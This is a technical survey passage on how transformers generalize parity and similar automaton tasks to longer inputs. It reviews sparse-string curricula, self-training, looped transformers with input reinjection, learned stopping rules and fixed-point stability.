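Some remedies change only the training data or its order, leaving the network and its required output the same. A length curriculum starts with short problems and moves on to longer ones. A statistics curriculum for parity starts with strings that contain few 1s. In self-training, the model labels problems slightly longer than those it has learned and then trains on its own labels. These remedies could speed up learning at the training lengths without making the model better on unseen lengths or counts of 1s, so the two effects need separate evidence.

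### Why strings with few ones make parity easier

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it works best when a partly right solution does better than guessing. For the parity of fair bits, a partly right solution does almost no better than guessing. Suppose a network must learn the parity of five particular bits in a string of 100 without knowing which five. If it has found four of them, its answer is still right only half the time, because the fifth bit flips the answer in half the strings.

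Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, show that strings with few ones remove this obstacle. Let each bit independently be 1 with probability p, and let μ = 1 − 2p. If a given relevant bit is 1, the answer is odd exactly when the other k − 1 relevant bits contain an even number of ones, which happens with probability (1 + μ^(k−1))/2. If the bit is 0, the answer is odd with probability (1 − μ^(k−1))/2. With fair bits, μ is zero and both probabilities are 50%. With p = 1% and k = 5, they are 96% and 4%. For an irrelevant bit, the answer is odd about 5% of the time either way. Each relevant bit is therefore correlated with the answer on its own, so gradient descent can find the relevant bits separately.

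The theory covers a mixture of many fair strings and a small share of sparse strings, which contain few 1s. A two-layer network first trains its lower layer on the sparse strings alone, so the weights on the relevant bits grow while the others stay close to zero. The upper layer then trains on the whole mixture. For a fixed k, this takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the string length d. If the share of sparse strings is below about 1/d⁴ and k is at least 6, any fully connected network of similar size that sees the strings in random order needs at least on the order of d² steps, because the fair strings swamp the few sparse strings in every batch. This lower bound assumes that training adds noise to the gradients, and nobody has proved it for ordinary noiseless training.

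In the experiments, a network with four hidden layers learned the parity of five bits out of 100. The sparse strings had one 1 on average, and the researchers picked them out by counting ones, so they didn't need to know which five bits mattered. The curriculum saved the most training examples when 1% of the strings were sparse. With the curriculum, the number of training steps did not depend on the share of sparse strings, but without it, the number rose as that share fell. When half the strings were sparse, the curriculum slowed learning.

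These results answer the question about speed but don't address unseen counts or lengths, because the test strings came from the same mixture as the training strings and all had 100 bits. The five relevant bits also contain at most five ones, and even the rarest counts, zero and five, each occur in one in 32 strings of fair random bits.

The parity task in the rest of this report also differs in that every bit is relevant. With p = 5%, the difference between the two probabilities above is 1.6 percentage points for a 40-bit string and about 0.00015 points for a 128-bit string. The ones would have to become rarer as the strings get longer, or training would have to start with short strings. Abbe and colleagues point out that these two approaches are related, because a 0 leaves the parity unchanged and the number of ones therefore acts as the length of the problem. A transformer that averages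 all the bits evenly also has less to gain, since it doesn't need to find out which bits matter.

### Covering more counts and more lengths

A mixture of bit probabilities could help a counting transformer for a different reason. Suppose training draws a new probability of a one for each 40-bit string, uniformly between 0 and 1. Every total from 0 to 40 then has probability 1/41, and all possible counts at each earlier position are equally likely too. Fair bits almost never produce a total near 0 or 40. The mixture would probably repair much of the failure that Liu and colleagues found when they changed the share of ones in strings of the training length, but it would not add entries above 40 to the model's table.

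Training on longer strings with correct labels adds entries to the model's lookup table. If training covers every count and position the model will encounter, a lookup table is good enough, and for a fixed maximum length this may be all a user needs. But the training data must grow with the range of counts and positions. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers needed about as much data, or more, to learn several lengths of modular addition together as to learn each separately, so learning short problems may do little to reduce the data needed for long ones.

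An experiment in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* suggests that covering the relevant counts in training may not be enough for length generalization. Its parity task accepts a string if it contains an even number of a's and at most 2k of them, for values of k from 2 to 64. A model that counts a's needs only a table of counts up to 2k and a rule that rejects larger ones. For k = 64, the table ends at 128, and training used strings of up to 256 symbols. The same kind of transformer generalized robustly to longer strings on majority and threshold counting but not on parity. One possible reason is that an average over more symbols separates neighbouring counts less clearly, even when those counts appeared in training.

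*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) proves that, for certain one- and two-layer transformers, training up to some minimum length is enough to generalize to longer inputs, and that this length grows with the size of the weights, among other things. The proofs rely on the idea that a short training string can stand in for a longer one when the network does nearly the same computation on both. This substitution fails for parity if the network averages the bits, because a short and a long string with the same share of ones can have different parities.

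### Training on the model's own answers

Longer problems with correct labels are easy to generate for parity but hard to obtain for many other tasks. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for them by having the model label slightly longer problems itself. The model is first trained on correctly labelled problems up to some length. In each round, the current model answers 50,000 new problems that are usually one step longer, and an optional filter discards suspicious answers. Training then continues on the original data and all the self-labelled data, with half of each batch drawn from the newest set.

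The main experiments used a transformer with six layers, 14 million weights and no positional encoding. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Correctly labelled range | Filter | Range after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 1–16 digits | none | 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1–10 symbols | none | more than 120 symbols |
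| Addition, first digit first | 1–10 digits | length | about 75 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | up to 5 × 5 digits | length and majority vote | 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 1–9 moves | majority vote | 30 moves |

On copying and reversed addition, the number of lengths beyond its training data at which a model stayed above 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so later rounds could safely increase the length in larger steps. With larger steps, multiplication reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, Lee and colleagues chose the step sizes by checking accuracy against the correct answers, which a user without those answers can't do.

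None of these tasks requires the model to output the state of a semiautomaton, although reversed addition comes close. The carry is either on or off. A pair of digits that adds up to 10 or more turns it on, a pair that adds up to 8 or less turns it off, and a pair that adds up to 9 leaves it unchanged. The carry at each position can be worked out from the answer digit and the two digits above it, so the model writes out its state as it goes, much like a parity model with a scratchpad. Lee and colleagues did not test parity or permutation composition.

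Huang, Wen and colleagues applied self-training to rearrangements of five objects, with the states written out, and extended the range from 5 operations to 160. Wang and colleagues also train on the model's own labels for swaps (prefix self-distillation), but in a looped transformer. These successes don't show that self-training works when the model gives only the final state in a single pass.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found that self-training can stall after the first round. They trained models of the same size on ordinary addition of 3 to 7 digits and made sure they were also accurate on 8. Self-training with the length filter of Lee and colleagues reached 9 digits in the first round and got no further in the remaining 15. The models' labels were mostly wrong from 10 digits on. Lee and colleagues had started with a wider range, using 2 million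 labelled examples of up to 10 digits. The comparison suggests that self-training depends heavily on how far the first model generalizes.

### How label errors build up

Going from length 16 to length 128 one step at a time takes 112 rounds. If each round keeps 99% of the previous round's label accuracy, the final labels are right 0.99^112 ≈ 32% of the time. To finish with 90% accuracy, each round would have to lose less than 0.1%. Doubling the length each round takes three rounds, which would leave 97% accuracy if each round still kept 99%. Each doubling is a bigger jump and probably loses more accuracy, but it could lose up to 31% and still do as well as the 112 small steps.

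For parity, accuracy can't keep falling this way forever, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. If each round flips a random 1% of the labels, accuracy after 112 rounds is 55%.

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy at the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the labels the model had trained on, as the formula assumes. But when they added wrong labels, the models tolerated them up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy collapsed. Models tolerated more after 20 rounds than after 5. Below the threshold, the models memorized the wrong labels but didn't generalize from them. Wrong labels that resembled the model's own mistakes, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random answers of the right length.

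Filtering labels before training raises the share that are correct. For multiplication of 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, five separately trained models were right 31% of the time on average. When at least four of them agreed, their answer was right 93.3% of the time. A correct answer was therefore about 31 times as likely to pass the vote as a wrong one. An equally selective filter would raise labels that were 99% correct to about 99.97%. If each round lost only the remaining 0.03%, accuracy would be about 96% after 112 rounds, compared with 32% if each round lost 1%.

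Neither filter suits parity. The length filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest answer to problems of the same size, but every parity answer is one symbol long, so none are removed. Shin and colleagues note that even in addition, this filter lets through wrong sums with the right number of digits. The majority vote works because separate models rarely make the same mistake in a long number. Parity has only two possible answers, so if five models guess at random, at least four will agree on 37.5% of the strings, and half of those majority answers will be wrong. Models that count may also share their errors. If all five output 0 for every count above the trained range, the vote keeps the wrong labels.

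Shin and colleagues replace the model's answer to a long problem with one assembled from its answers to shorter problems. For addition, they join the sums of two blocks of digits, which gives the wrong result if a carry crosses from one block into the other. After eight rounds, mean accuracy on 8 to 23 digits was 33.5% without a filter and 93.7% with a filter that removed examples with such carries. The model trained with the filter could still solve problems with a carry between blocks.

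Filtering does less well when it removes every example with a certain kind of answer. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol, and the method built long strings by joining short ones. The filter discarded strings in which a run crossed the join. Accuracy then fell nearly to zero on runs three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

This approach would suit parity better than addition. The parity of any string follows from the parities of its two halves, so no filter is needed. If the label for each half is independently wrong 1% of the time, the combined label is wrong 1.98% of the time, slightly less than 2% because two errors cancel. Three doublings would extend the strings from 16 bits to 128. Shin and colleagues did not try parity, and a model trained this way would still have to learn to give the answer in one pass.

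### A wider range or a different computation

Training on longer, correctly labeled inputs can add entries to a counting model's parity table without changing how the model computes parity, so it will still fail at the first count beyond the table's last entry.

Self-training can't fill in a table this way. If the model has no entry for 41 ones, its label for a string with 41 ones is a guess, and training on that guess only makes the model repeat it more consistently. The method can work only if the model's computation already works on inputs slightly longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues found that parity models performed at chance on strings only five bits longer than those in training, so self-training on final answers alone would probably fail early. The many successful rounds in a row on copying and addition suggest that those models had learned something more general than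 a separate answer for each length.

Self-training may only improve how reliably a model carries out a computation it already has. In the proof by Huang, Wen and colleagues, for example, the later rounds only sharpen attention and leave the transition rule in the MLP unchanged.

Training can in principle change the computation a model learns. Li and colleagues steered models toward one of two ways of tracking rearranged objects by training them on another task first. But more data doesn't add layers, so depth still limits how many swaps a network can combine in pairs, however long its curriculum.

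With a suitable algorithm, however, the training range can be tiny. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) trains a model that can delete tokens to compute parity, using only strings of length two. The model repeatedly looks at the first two bits and deletes any zeros, or both bits if they are ones. Two-bit strings cover every case that arises in this procedure, and the model, with about 200 weights, was correct at every length tested.

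A curriculum experiment could test whether a model has learned a new computation or only widened its table of counts by varying length and the number of ones independently. The training strings would grow from 16 to 128 bits but never contain more than 40 ones, and the test strings would have the same lengths and up to 128 ones. A model that had only widened its table would start to fail just above 40 ones at every length, while a step-by-step or pairwise solution would not. Several algorithms could still produce the same accuracy or the same pattern in the hidden vectors, since Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm. Activation patching between strings with 40 and 41 ones would test directly whether the model uses the count.

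## A looped transformer that runs one loop per input bit

A fixed-depth transformer performs the same number of sequential steps on every input, even if it is trained on longer or more varied strings. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run more steps on a longer string without more weights. On parity, it could update its state once per bit, as a recurrent network does, and keep the intermediate states in its hidden vectors instead of writing them as tokens.

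### Earlier networks that reuse their layers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied one shared transformer block repeatedly, with a learned rule for when to stop at each position. After training on 40-digit strings, the model copied 35% of 400-digit strings without an error, compared with 3% for an ordinary transformer. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) reused the layers of convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a position only with its neighbours. These networks learned to output the running parity at every position of 32-bit strings, and they solved over 90% of somewhat longer strings when they ran for more iterations than in training.

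Too many iterations could also ruin the output. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this problem overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They prevented it by feeding the original input into every iteration. They also trained the network to continue from the result of a random number of earlier iterations, so that its behaviour couldn't depend on the iteration number. After training on 32-bit strings, their networks solved over 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 iterations. Networks that didn't receive the input at every iteration solved almost none.

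### One step, repeated n times

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, combined looping with RASP-L, the loop-free language that Zhou and colleagues used to predict which tasks transformers carry over to longer inputs. Parity has no known RASP-L program, but it has a short one if the program may repeat a step. Fan and colleagues call a program n-RASP-L if it has the form

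answer = P_post(P′(P′(… P′(P_pre(x)) …))), with P′ applied T(n) times.

Here x is the input, n is the problem length, and T(n) is the number of repetitions. The preparation P_pre, the repeated step P′ and the final clean-up P_post must all be RASP-L programs. T(n) is n for parity and for copying n symbols, and n + 1 for adding two n-digit binary numbers.

In the parity program, the input is the string followed by an end mark and some padding, and the answer appears at the end mark. Before the first loop, the program replaces the end mark and padding with zeros and sets a running answer to 0 at every position. Each loop shifts the bits one place to the right, then combines them with the running answer using XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The table shows the program on 1011, with the end mark as the fifth position.

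| Loops done | Shifted bits | Running answer at all positions | Running answer at the end mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 |

The answer is 1, because 1011 has an odd number of ones. After t loops, the end mark holds the parity of the last t bits, so the program works through the string from the last bit to the first. The order of the bits doesn't affect parity. The other positions do the same for the bits before them. After the fourth loop, positions 2 to 5 hold 1, 1, 0 and 1, which are the states that the parity automaton passes through. A fifth loop would bring only a 0 to the end mark, leaving the answer unchanged.

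Every value in this program is 0 or 1, and every loop looks exactly one place back. A string of 200 bits needs more loops than one of 20, but the values don't get larger and the lookups don't get longer. The copying program similarly shifts the whole string one place to the right n times, replacing one lookup at distance n with n lookups at distance one. The addition program adds the digits without carrying, keeps the carries in a separate row, shifts the sum by one place so that the two line up, and repeats.

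### Training without intermediate labels

The program shows that a suitable repeated step exists, but training still has to find one. For parity, Fan and colleagues used a single GPT-2 layer as the shared block, with vectors of 256 numbers and 64 attention heads. If M is the block and e stands for the embeddings of the input, the hidden state after loop t is

h_t = M(h_{t−1} + e)

from the second loop on. Adding e in every loop is called input reinjection. It keeps the original bits available however many loops have run, much as the networks of Bansal and colleagues received the input at every iteration. The model has no positional encoding, in keeping with RASP-L.

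For a string of n bits, the block runs n times, and the model outputs the whole answer at once, including the padding after it, instead of token by token. The loss compares only the output after loop n with the right answer, so the training data need the number of loops for each example but, unlike scratchpad data, no labels for the intermediate states. Training ran for 100,000 steps, starting with the shortest strings and raising the maximum length every 500 steps. Each step used 64 new random strings, for a total of 6.4 million.

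Training on strings of different lengths can push the block toward learning a reusable step, even though only final answers have labels. The block must give the right answer after three loops for a 3-bit string and after four loops for a 4-bit string, using the same weights in every loop. In an ordinary transformer, the third layer could learn a computation that is useful only at that position. Such specialization helps a shared block less, because the block has to give correct answers after 1, 2, 3 and more loops. Fan and colleagues expect it to learn a step that also works for more loops than were used in training.

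This argument makes the block more likely to learn a reusable step but doesn't guarantee it. In principle, the block could use the counting shortcut in the first loop and keep the answer through the remaining loops, which would match every training label but still fail on higher counts. It could also combine bits in pairs and finish well before loop n.

Sharing weights across loops doesn't by itself determine what each loop does. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found this on a different task in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They trained looped transformers to follow arrows through a graph and name the node eight steps away, with labels only for the final answer, and then decoded a prediction after every loop. In one model with eight loops, some predictions advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. In another model, with six loops, the pace was irregular. Every training question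 had eight steps, and each model always ran the same number of loops, so the models never had to give correct answers at different depths. The experiments therefore don't test the argument of Fan and colleagues, but they suggest that any pressure toward one step per loop has to come from the training examples.

### Strings of more than 40 bits

Fan and colleagues trained the parity models on strings of up to about 20 bits. They tested them on 6,400 random strings at each length and averaged exact-match accuracy over five training runs. The models were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits.

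A table of counts that ends at 20 can't explain this result, because it would give the right answer for only about three quarters of random 40-bit strings. The looped models must have computed something that stays reliable beyond the counts seen in training. However, Fan and colleagues changed only the length of the strings. They did not report results for strings with an unusual share of ones, which the fixed-depth models of Liu and colleagues failed on even at the training length.

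The paper compares the looped model with three transformers that generate the answer token by token. These have 20 layers or loops, matching the largest number of loops the looped model ran in training. All models used the same length curriculum. Besides parity, the tests covered copying, binary addition, multiplication, writing the number of ones in binary (binary sum), and listing the distinct symbols of a string (unique set).

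| Model | Layers applied to an n-bit parity string | Weights | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, loops matched to length | n | Shared | Best on the tasks studied |
| Ordinary transformer, 20 times as deep as the block | 20 | Separate | Poor on parity, copying and addition |
| The same with 20 pause tokens | 20 | Separate | Slightly better on binary sum and unique set |
| Looped 20 times at every length | 20 | Shared | Better on addition, copying and multiplication |

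Pause tokens are dummy tokens placed before the answer. They give the model more positions to compute with but no extra sequential steps, so they don't help with a step that has to run many times in a row.

The last row of the table separates the effect of sharing weights from that of matching the number of loops to the input length. Sharing weights helped on some tasks, but a fixed number of loops was not enough. The parity program shows one reason. With 20 loops, only the last 20 bits reach the end mark, so the program would ignore the first half of a 40-bit string. To handle longer strings, a model with a fixed 20 loops would have to use a faster method, and training on strings of up to 20 bits doesn't favor methods that work beyond that length.

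These three models also output the answer differently from the main one, so Fan and colleagues trained other versions, with and without loops, that produce the whole answer at once. The version whose number of loops matched the input length still did best. The output format should matter little for parity, since its answer is a single bit.

The addition results suggest that the models need not follow the programs that inspired the method. The program for addition takes n + 1 loops, but Fan and colleagues trained with n loops, and the models were still almost perfect on inputs ten digits longer than those in training. Their block had three layers, so a single loop could do more than one step of the program.

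### Leaving out the input

Fan and colleagues also trained the looped model without input reinjection. Reinjection generally improved accuracy on longer inputs, but the gain was clearer on addition, binary sum and unique set than on parity. This is plausible because the parity program carries a shifted copy of the bits from loop to loop and never uses the original string again. The copy is exact in the program, but in a trained network small errors may build up over many loops.

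Wu and colleagues trained three parity models on strings of up to 20 bits, without reinjection but otherwise mostly following the setup of Fan and colleagues. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, with one loop per bit, the models scored between 35% and 45%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing the bit, possibly because the evaluation also counts errors in the padding after the answer.

The loop that gave the right answer also drifted away from loop n by about 0.6 to 1.3 loops for every 100 additional bits. It came earlier than loop n in one model and later in the other two. This drift would be hard to notice at 20 bits, but over 400 bits it adds up to between two and five loops.

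The researchers then froze one of these models and trained a small linear layer that adjusted the hidden state before each loop. This cut the model's drift from 0.96 to 0.18 loops per 100 bits and raised its accuracy on strings of 101 to 500 bits from 45% to 74%. On longer strings, the adjusted model did worse than the original. In another model, accuracy rose by only about one point and the drift got worse, so timing is only part of the problem.

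These results show that a looped model can fail on strings far longer than those in training, even when the number of loops matches the length. The models of Fan and colleagues had reinjection, so the results don't show how those models would do on 500 bits.

### Deciding when to stop

In their main results, Fan and colleagues gave the model the correct number of loops at test time. For parity, this is the number of bits, but in other problems the number of steps may not be obvious from the input. They therefore also tested a rule based on the model's confidence. The model produces an answer after each loop, up to a chosen maximum, and the rule picks the loop at which the model gives its answer the highest probability. If that probability is 70% after loop 3, 99% after loop 4 and 80% after loop 5, the rule picks loop 4. Schwarzschild and colleagues had selected iterations by confidence in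 much the same way.

The rule can choose the stopping loop for each string separately, or choose one for all test strings of the same length by averaging over them. Both versions worked almost equally well on addition, copying, multiplication and unique set. Although training did not require it, the models on these tasks kept their answer for some loops after finding it, so stopping a little late did no harm.

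On parity and binary sum, the output kept changing after the model had reached the right answer. Averaging over the whole test set still found the right loop, but choosing a loop for each string separately was less accurate. The parity program suggests why. On 1011, its running answers after the four loops are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each is a definite bit, and nothing marks the last as final. A model that worked like this could be just as confident in an early answer as in the final one.

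Averaging removes some of these accidents, since a model is unlikely to be equally confident too early on thousands of different strings. This works only when many problems of the same length are available and need the same number of loops. For a single parity string, setting the number of loops from its length is simpler and more reliable. Parity and binary sum are sensitive to the exact number of loops, so Fan and colleagues also averaged the model's weights over recent training steps for these two tasks, which helped.

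Once the parity program has found the answer, further loops don't change it. The recurrent networks of Bansal and colleagues also settled on their answers, so they could run for many more iterations without a stopping rule. Those networks were trained from random starting points with a label for the running parity at every position, while the models of Fan and colleagues had a label only for the final parity and only after loop n. For a 10-bit string, training therefore didn't specify what the output should be after loop 11.

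A learned stopping rule would avoid the need to know the number of steps, and it can adapt to a problem's difficulty within the training range. On questions about short stories, Dehghani and colleagues' model with such a rule used an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The rule may not add enough steps beyond the training range. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that a Universal Transformer with this kind of rule barely increased its number of steps on problems deeper than those it had trained on. When deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another, it was at chance from eight steps onward.

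Stopping rules learned together with the network may also harm training. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained looped transformers on arithmetic expressions modulo 23. In the usual method, the learned rule also determines how much each loop's output counts in the training loss. They instead gave each loop a fixed weight during training and added a simple confidence-based stopping rule afterwards. This often matched or beat the learned rule, and they attribute the difference mainly to the learned rule's effect on the network. Their training and test expressions both had up to ten operations, so the result doesn't show whether the confidence rule works on longer ones.

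### What one loop per bit costs

Fan and colleagues' method needs only the number of steps for each training example, whereas a scratchpad needs all the intermediate states. The number is easy to supply for parity, copying and addition, but for many problems nobody knows it in advance. Tying the number of loops to input length may also be a problem, since Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, blame it for large differences between training runs on longer inputs.

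Like a scratchpad, running one loop per bit is slower than a shortcut. A 128-bit string takes 128 loops, while combining the bits in pairs would take seven layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers of logarithmic depth can recognize every language that a finite automaton recognizes, so in theory a looped transformer doesn't need one loop per symbol. But it would have to learn the faster solution, and training with one loop per bit doesn't favor that solution.

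Total computation grows faster than the number of loops, because every loop processes the whole string again and attention compares each position with all earlier ones. Doubling the length doubles the number of loops and roughly quadruples the work in each, so the total grows about eightfold, compared with fourfold for a fixed-depth transformer. Stopping by confidence takes even more computation, because the model has to run the maximum number of loops before it can pick one.

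Training also has to pass gradients back through every loop, which takes a lot of computation when there are many loops. Fan and colleagues kept both the training lengths and the number of loops small because they lacked computing resources. They suggest that training could skip the gradients for earlier loops, though this might lower accuracy. They also expect more varied training data to let the model handle longer inputs.

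The definition of n-RASP-L allows only one repeated step, so it excludes tasks that need several different loops one after another. Parity avoids all of these complications except the extra computation, since one layer can do the step and the length of the string gives the number of loops. However, the parity tests went only a little beyond twice the training length. The success at 40 bits is strong evidence that the model isn't using a table of counts, but a timing error as small as those Wu and colleagues measured could easily go unnoticed at that length.

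## Looped models that differ only beyond the training lengths

The carry in binary addition is a two-state automaton. Two ones turn it on, two zeros turn it off, and a one and a zero leave it unchanged. In 1011 + 0110 = 10001, the carry is off after the rightmost column and on after the other three. This automaton works like the switch that fixed-depth transformers failed to track on longer inputs. Kuo and colleagues made binary addition their main task for looped transformers and repeated the same training 32 times. Runs that were about equally accurate at the training lengths differed widely in accuracy on longer numbers.

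### Thirty-two runs of the same training

The models follow the design of Fan and colleagues, with input reinjection and no positional encoding, and use a shared block of three layers. Training used numbers with fewer than 20 digits, and the tests used numbers with 20 to 60 digits in steps of five. An answer counted as correct only if every digit and the end mark were right. Kuo and colleagues compared two fixed loop schedules, one loop per digit and 20 loops for every input. They also trained two ordinary transformers, one with three layers, which has as many weights as the shared block, and one with 60 layers, which matches the computation of 20 loops.

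A looped model can give an answer after every loop, so its accuracy depends on which answer the researchers score. They used three measures:

- Accuracy at the best loop counts a problem of length n as solved if the answer is right after any of the first n + 2 loops. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It reveals whether the model reaches that answer at all.
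- Accuracy under the model's own stopping rule scores only the loop that the schedule picks, such as loop n.
- The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the answer changes from one loop to the next.

Accuracy at the best loop is a useful measure for addition because a model is unlikely to produce a correct sum of more than 20 digits by chance. It would be almost useless for parity, which Kuo and colleagues did not test, because a model that kept switching its output between 0 and 1 would be right at some loop on every string.

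The ordinary transformers learned the training lengths but got much worse just beyond them. Some looped runs stayed accurate on much longer numbers, while others collapsed soon after 20 digits. At the longer lengths, the standard deviation of best-loop accuracy across runs averaged 12.2 percentage points with one loop per digit and 8.7 with 20 loops, compared with 0.9 for the 3-layer transformer and 0.5 for the 60-layer one. The ordinary transformers probably varied less because they all scored close to zero, not because they are more dependable.

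If the digits are random, long carries are unlikely to cause the failures. Half of all columns would leave the carry unchanged, and the longest run of such columns would typically be about four in a 19-digit problem and five in a 60-digit one.

Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the training data did not reduce the spread. With one loop per digit, it was higher, at about 0.16 in both cases. Either source of randomness alone is therefore enough to make otherwise identical training runs diverge.

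The models with one loop per digit also did worse on average than earlier results suggested. Fan and colleagues reported almost perfect addition at ten digits beyond the training lengths, but in the new experiments mean accuracy at the best loop reached 90% only at 20 digits. One difference is that Fan and colleagues started training with short problems, while Kuo and colleagues apparently did not. Kuo and colleagues report an average of 18.97 loops per training batch, which is the average expected for batches of 64 problems with lengths drawn evenly from 1 to 19. Nobody has tested whether this difference in training explains the gap.

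### Training at more than one loop count

With one loop per digit, a model always runs 7 loops on a 7-digit problem. It is never trained on its answer to that problem after 6 or 8 loops, so it can come to depend on the link between length and loop count. Kuo and colleagues attribute the spread between runs to this false correlation.

To break the link, they drew the loop count at random from a window around the length, usually n − 5 to n + 5, and kept it between 1 and 20. A 15-digit problem then runs for 10 to 20 loops, so the model must have the answer by loop 10 and still give it at loop 20. The parity program of Fan and colleagues would fail to do this, because after n − 5 loops it has processed only the last n − 5 bits.

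Random loop counts reduced the spread between runs. Predictions also changed less from loop to loop, and each model was accurate over a wider range of loop counts. A window of 10 on either side also reduced the spread, but typical accuracy was lower than with a window of 5.

The link between length and loop count can't be the whole explanation, because the runs still differed widely when every input got 20 loops. Varying the loop count around 20 cut the standard deviation of the runs' average accuracy from 7.4 to 4.7 points and left the mean at 34.2%. Kuo and colleagues also give a broader explanation that fits both schedules, which is that each example is trained at a single loop count, so the model can learn details that work only at that count.

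They argue that the gradients at neighbouring loop counts share one part and differ in another, and that averaging over several counts cancels much of the part that differs. To test this, they trained each example at every loop count in the window at once. The standard deviation was 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for random loop counts and 9.9 for exactly one loop per digit. Training at several loop counts was therefore enough to stabilize the runs without randomness, although random counts gave slightly higher accuracy, 30.9% against 27.6%.

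### A learned stopping rule

The window is a guess about which loop counts are useful. Kuo and colleagues' RL-Halting, where RL stands for reinforcement learning, instead learns a probability for each loop count. After loop t, a small linear layer reads the average hidden state and outputs r_t, the probability of stopping now if the model hasn't stopped yet. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is

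r_t (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) ⋯ (1 − r_{t−1}).

If the first three values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the model stops at loop 1 with probability 10%, at loop 2 with 45% and at loop 3 with 36%. Training assigns loop 20 whatever probability is left after the earlier loops.

For each example, training draws one loop count from these probabilities and computes the error at that count. The shared block learns from that error in the usual way. The stopping layer gets a reward equal to the negative of the error, so counts that lead to smaller errors become more likely. Training also adds a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Without it, the rule settled on almost the same small loop count every time, and accuracy at the best loop was 12.5% instead of 45.0%.

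An older method, PonderNet, computes the error at every loop and weights it by the stopping probability. It reached 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points, and often collapsed to a nearly fixed loop count even with a bonus. Kuo and colleagues suggest that it collapses because loop counts that start out slightly more likely get more training, which makes them even more likely.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the longer lengths, first at the best loop and then under the model's own stopping rule. The tasks are addition, nested brackets of one kind, listing the distinct symbols of a string, and copying.

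| Task | 20 loops | One loop per digit or symbol | Random, within 5 of the length | RL-Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 34.2 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 39.2 |
| Brackets | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 97.5 / 93.2 |
| Distinct symbols | 66.1 / 24.4 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |
| Copying | 62.3 / 33.0 | 68.7 / 43.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

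The gap between the two figures is large for both fixed schedules. With 20 loops, models often reached the right answer at an earlier loop but gave a wrong one at loop 20. Random loop counts nearly eliminated the gap on every task. RL-Halting had the highest accuracy on three tasks and the smallest standard deviations on all four, at 2.7 to 3.6 points, compared with 9.9 to 33.3 for one loop per digit or symbol. Its addition models still failed on most of the longer problems.

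The copying results show that a stable model can still be wrong. RL-Halting cut the standard deviation from 13.2 to 2.7 points, but its accuracy at the best loop was 25 points lower than with one loop per symbol. The runs gave similar results, and their answers depended little on the loop count, but most had learned a computation that doesn't extend to longer strings. RL-Halting's limit of 30 loops at test time can't explain the failure, because accuracy was almost as low at the best loop, which was chosen from up to n + 2 loops.

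The successful models did not need one loop per symbol. On brackets, RL-Halting scored 93.2% with at most 30 loops, although six of the nine test lengths exceed 30 symbols. On addition, limiting training to 10 loops gave slightly higher accuracy at the best loop than allowing 20 (48.7% versus 45.0%), even though the training problems had up to 19 digits.

### Fixed points

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) analyzes when extra loops do no harm. The analysis uses fixed points, which are hidden states that another loop leaves unchanged.

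Running parity has a natural fixed point. Suppose each position starts at 0 and, in every loop, combines its own bit with the parity held by its left neighbour, using XOR. On 1011, the positions hold 1011 after the first loop, then 1110, 1100 and 1101. The last of these is the correct sequence of states, and a fifth loop reproduces it. Each loop uses the original bits again, which is what input reinjection provides. (Labovich calls it recall.)

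A one-number example shows why reinjection matters in general. If each loop halves the state x and adds the input u, the state approaches 2u from any starting point, so the result depends on the input. If each loop only halves the state, the state approaches zero whatever the input was. If each loop multiplies the state by 1.1, it never settles.

Labovich extends this to networks and identifies three requirements:

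- The fixed point must attract nearby states. This holds if the spectral radius, which measures how much repeated loops stretch small deviations in the long run, is below 1.
- The fixed point must depend on the input. Labovich proves under mild assumptions that a network without reinjection almost always has only isolated fixed points, all set in advance, so the input can at most select one of them. With reinjection, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes.
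- The weights that meet the other two conditions must form a broad region. If the region is narrow, small differences in training can push a model out of it.
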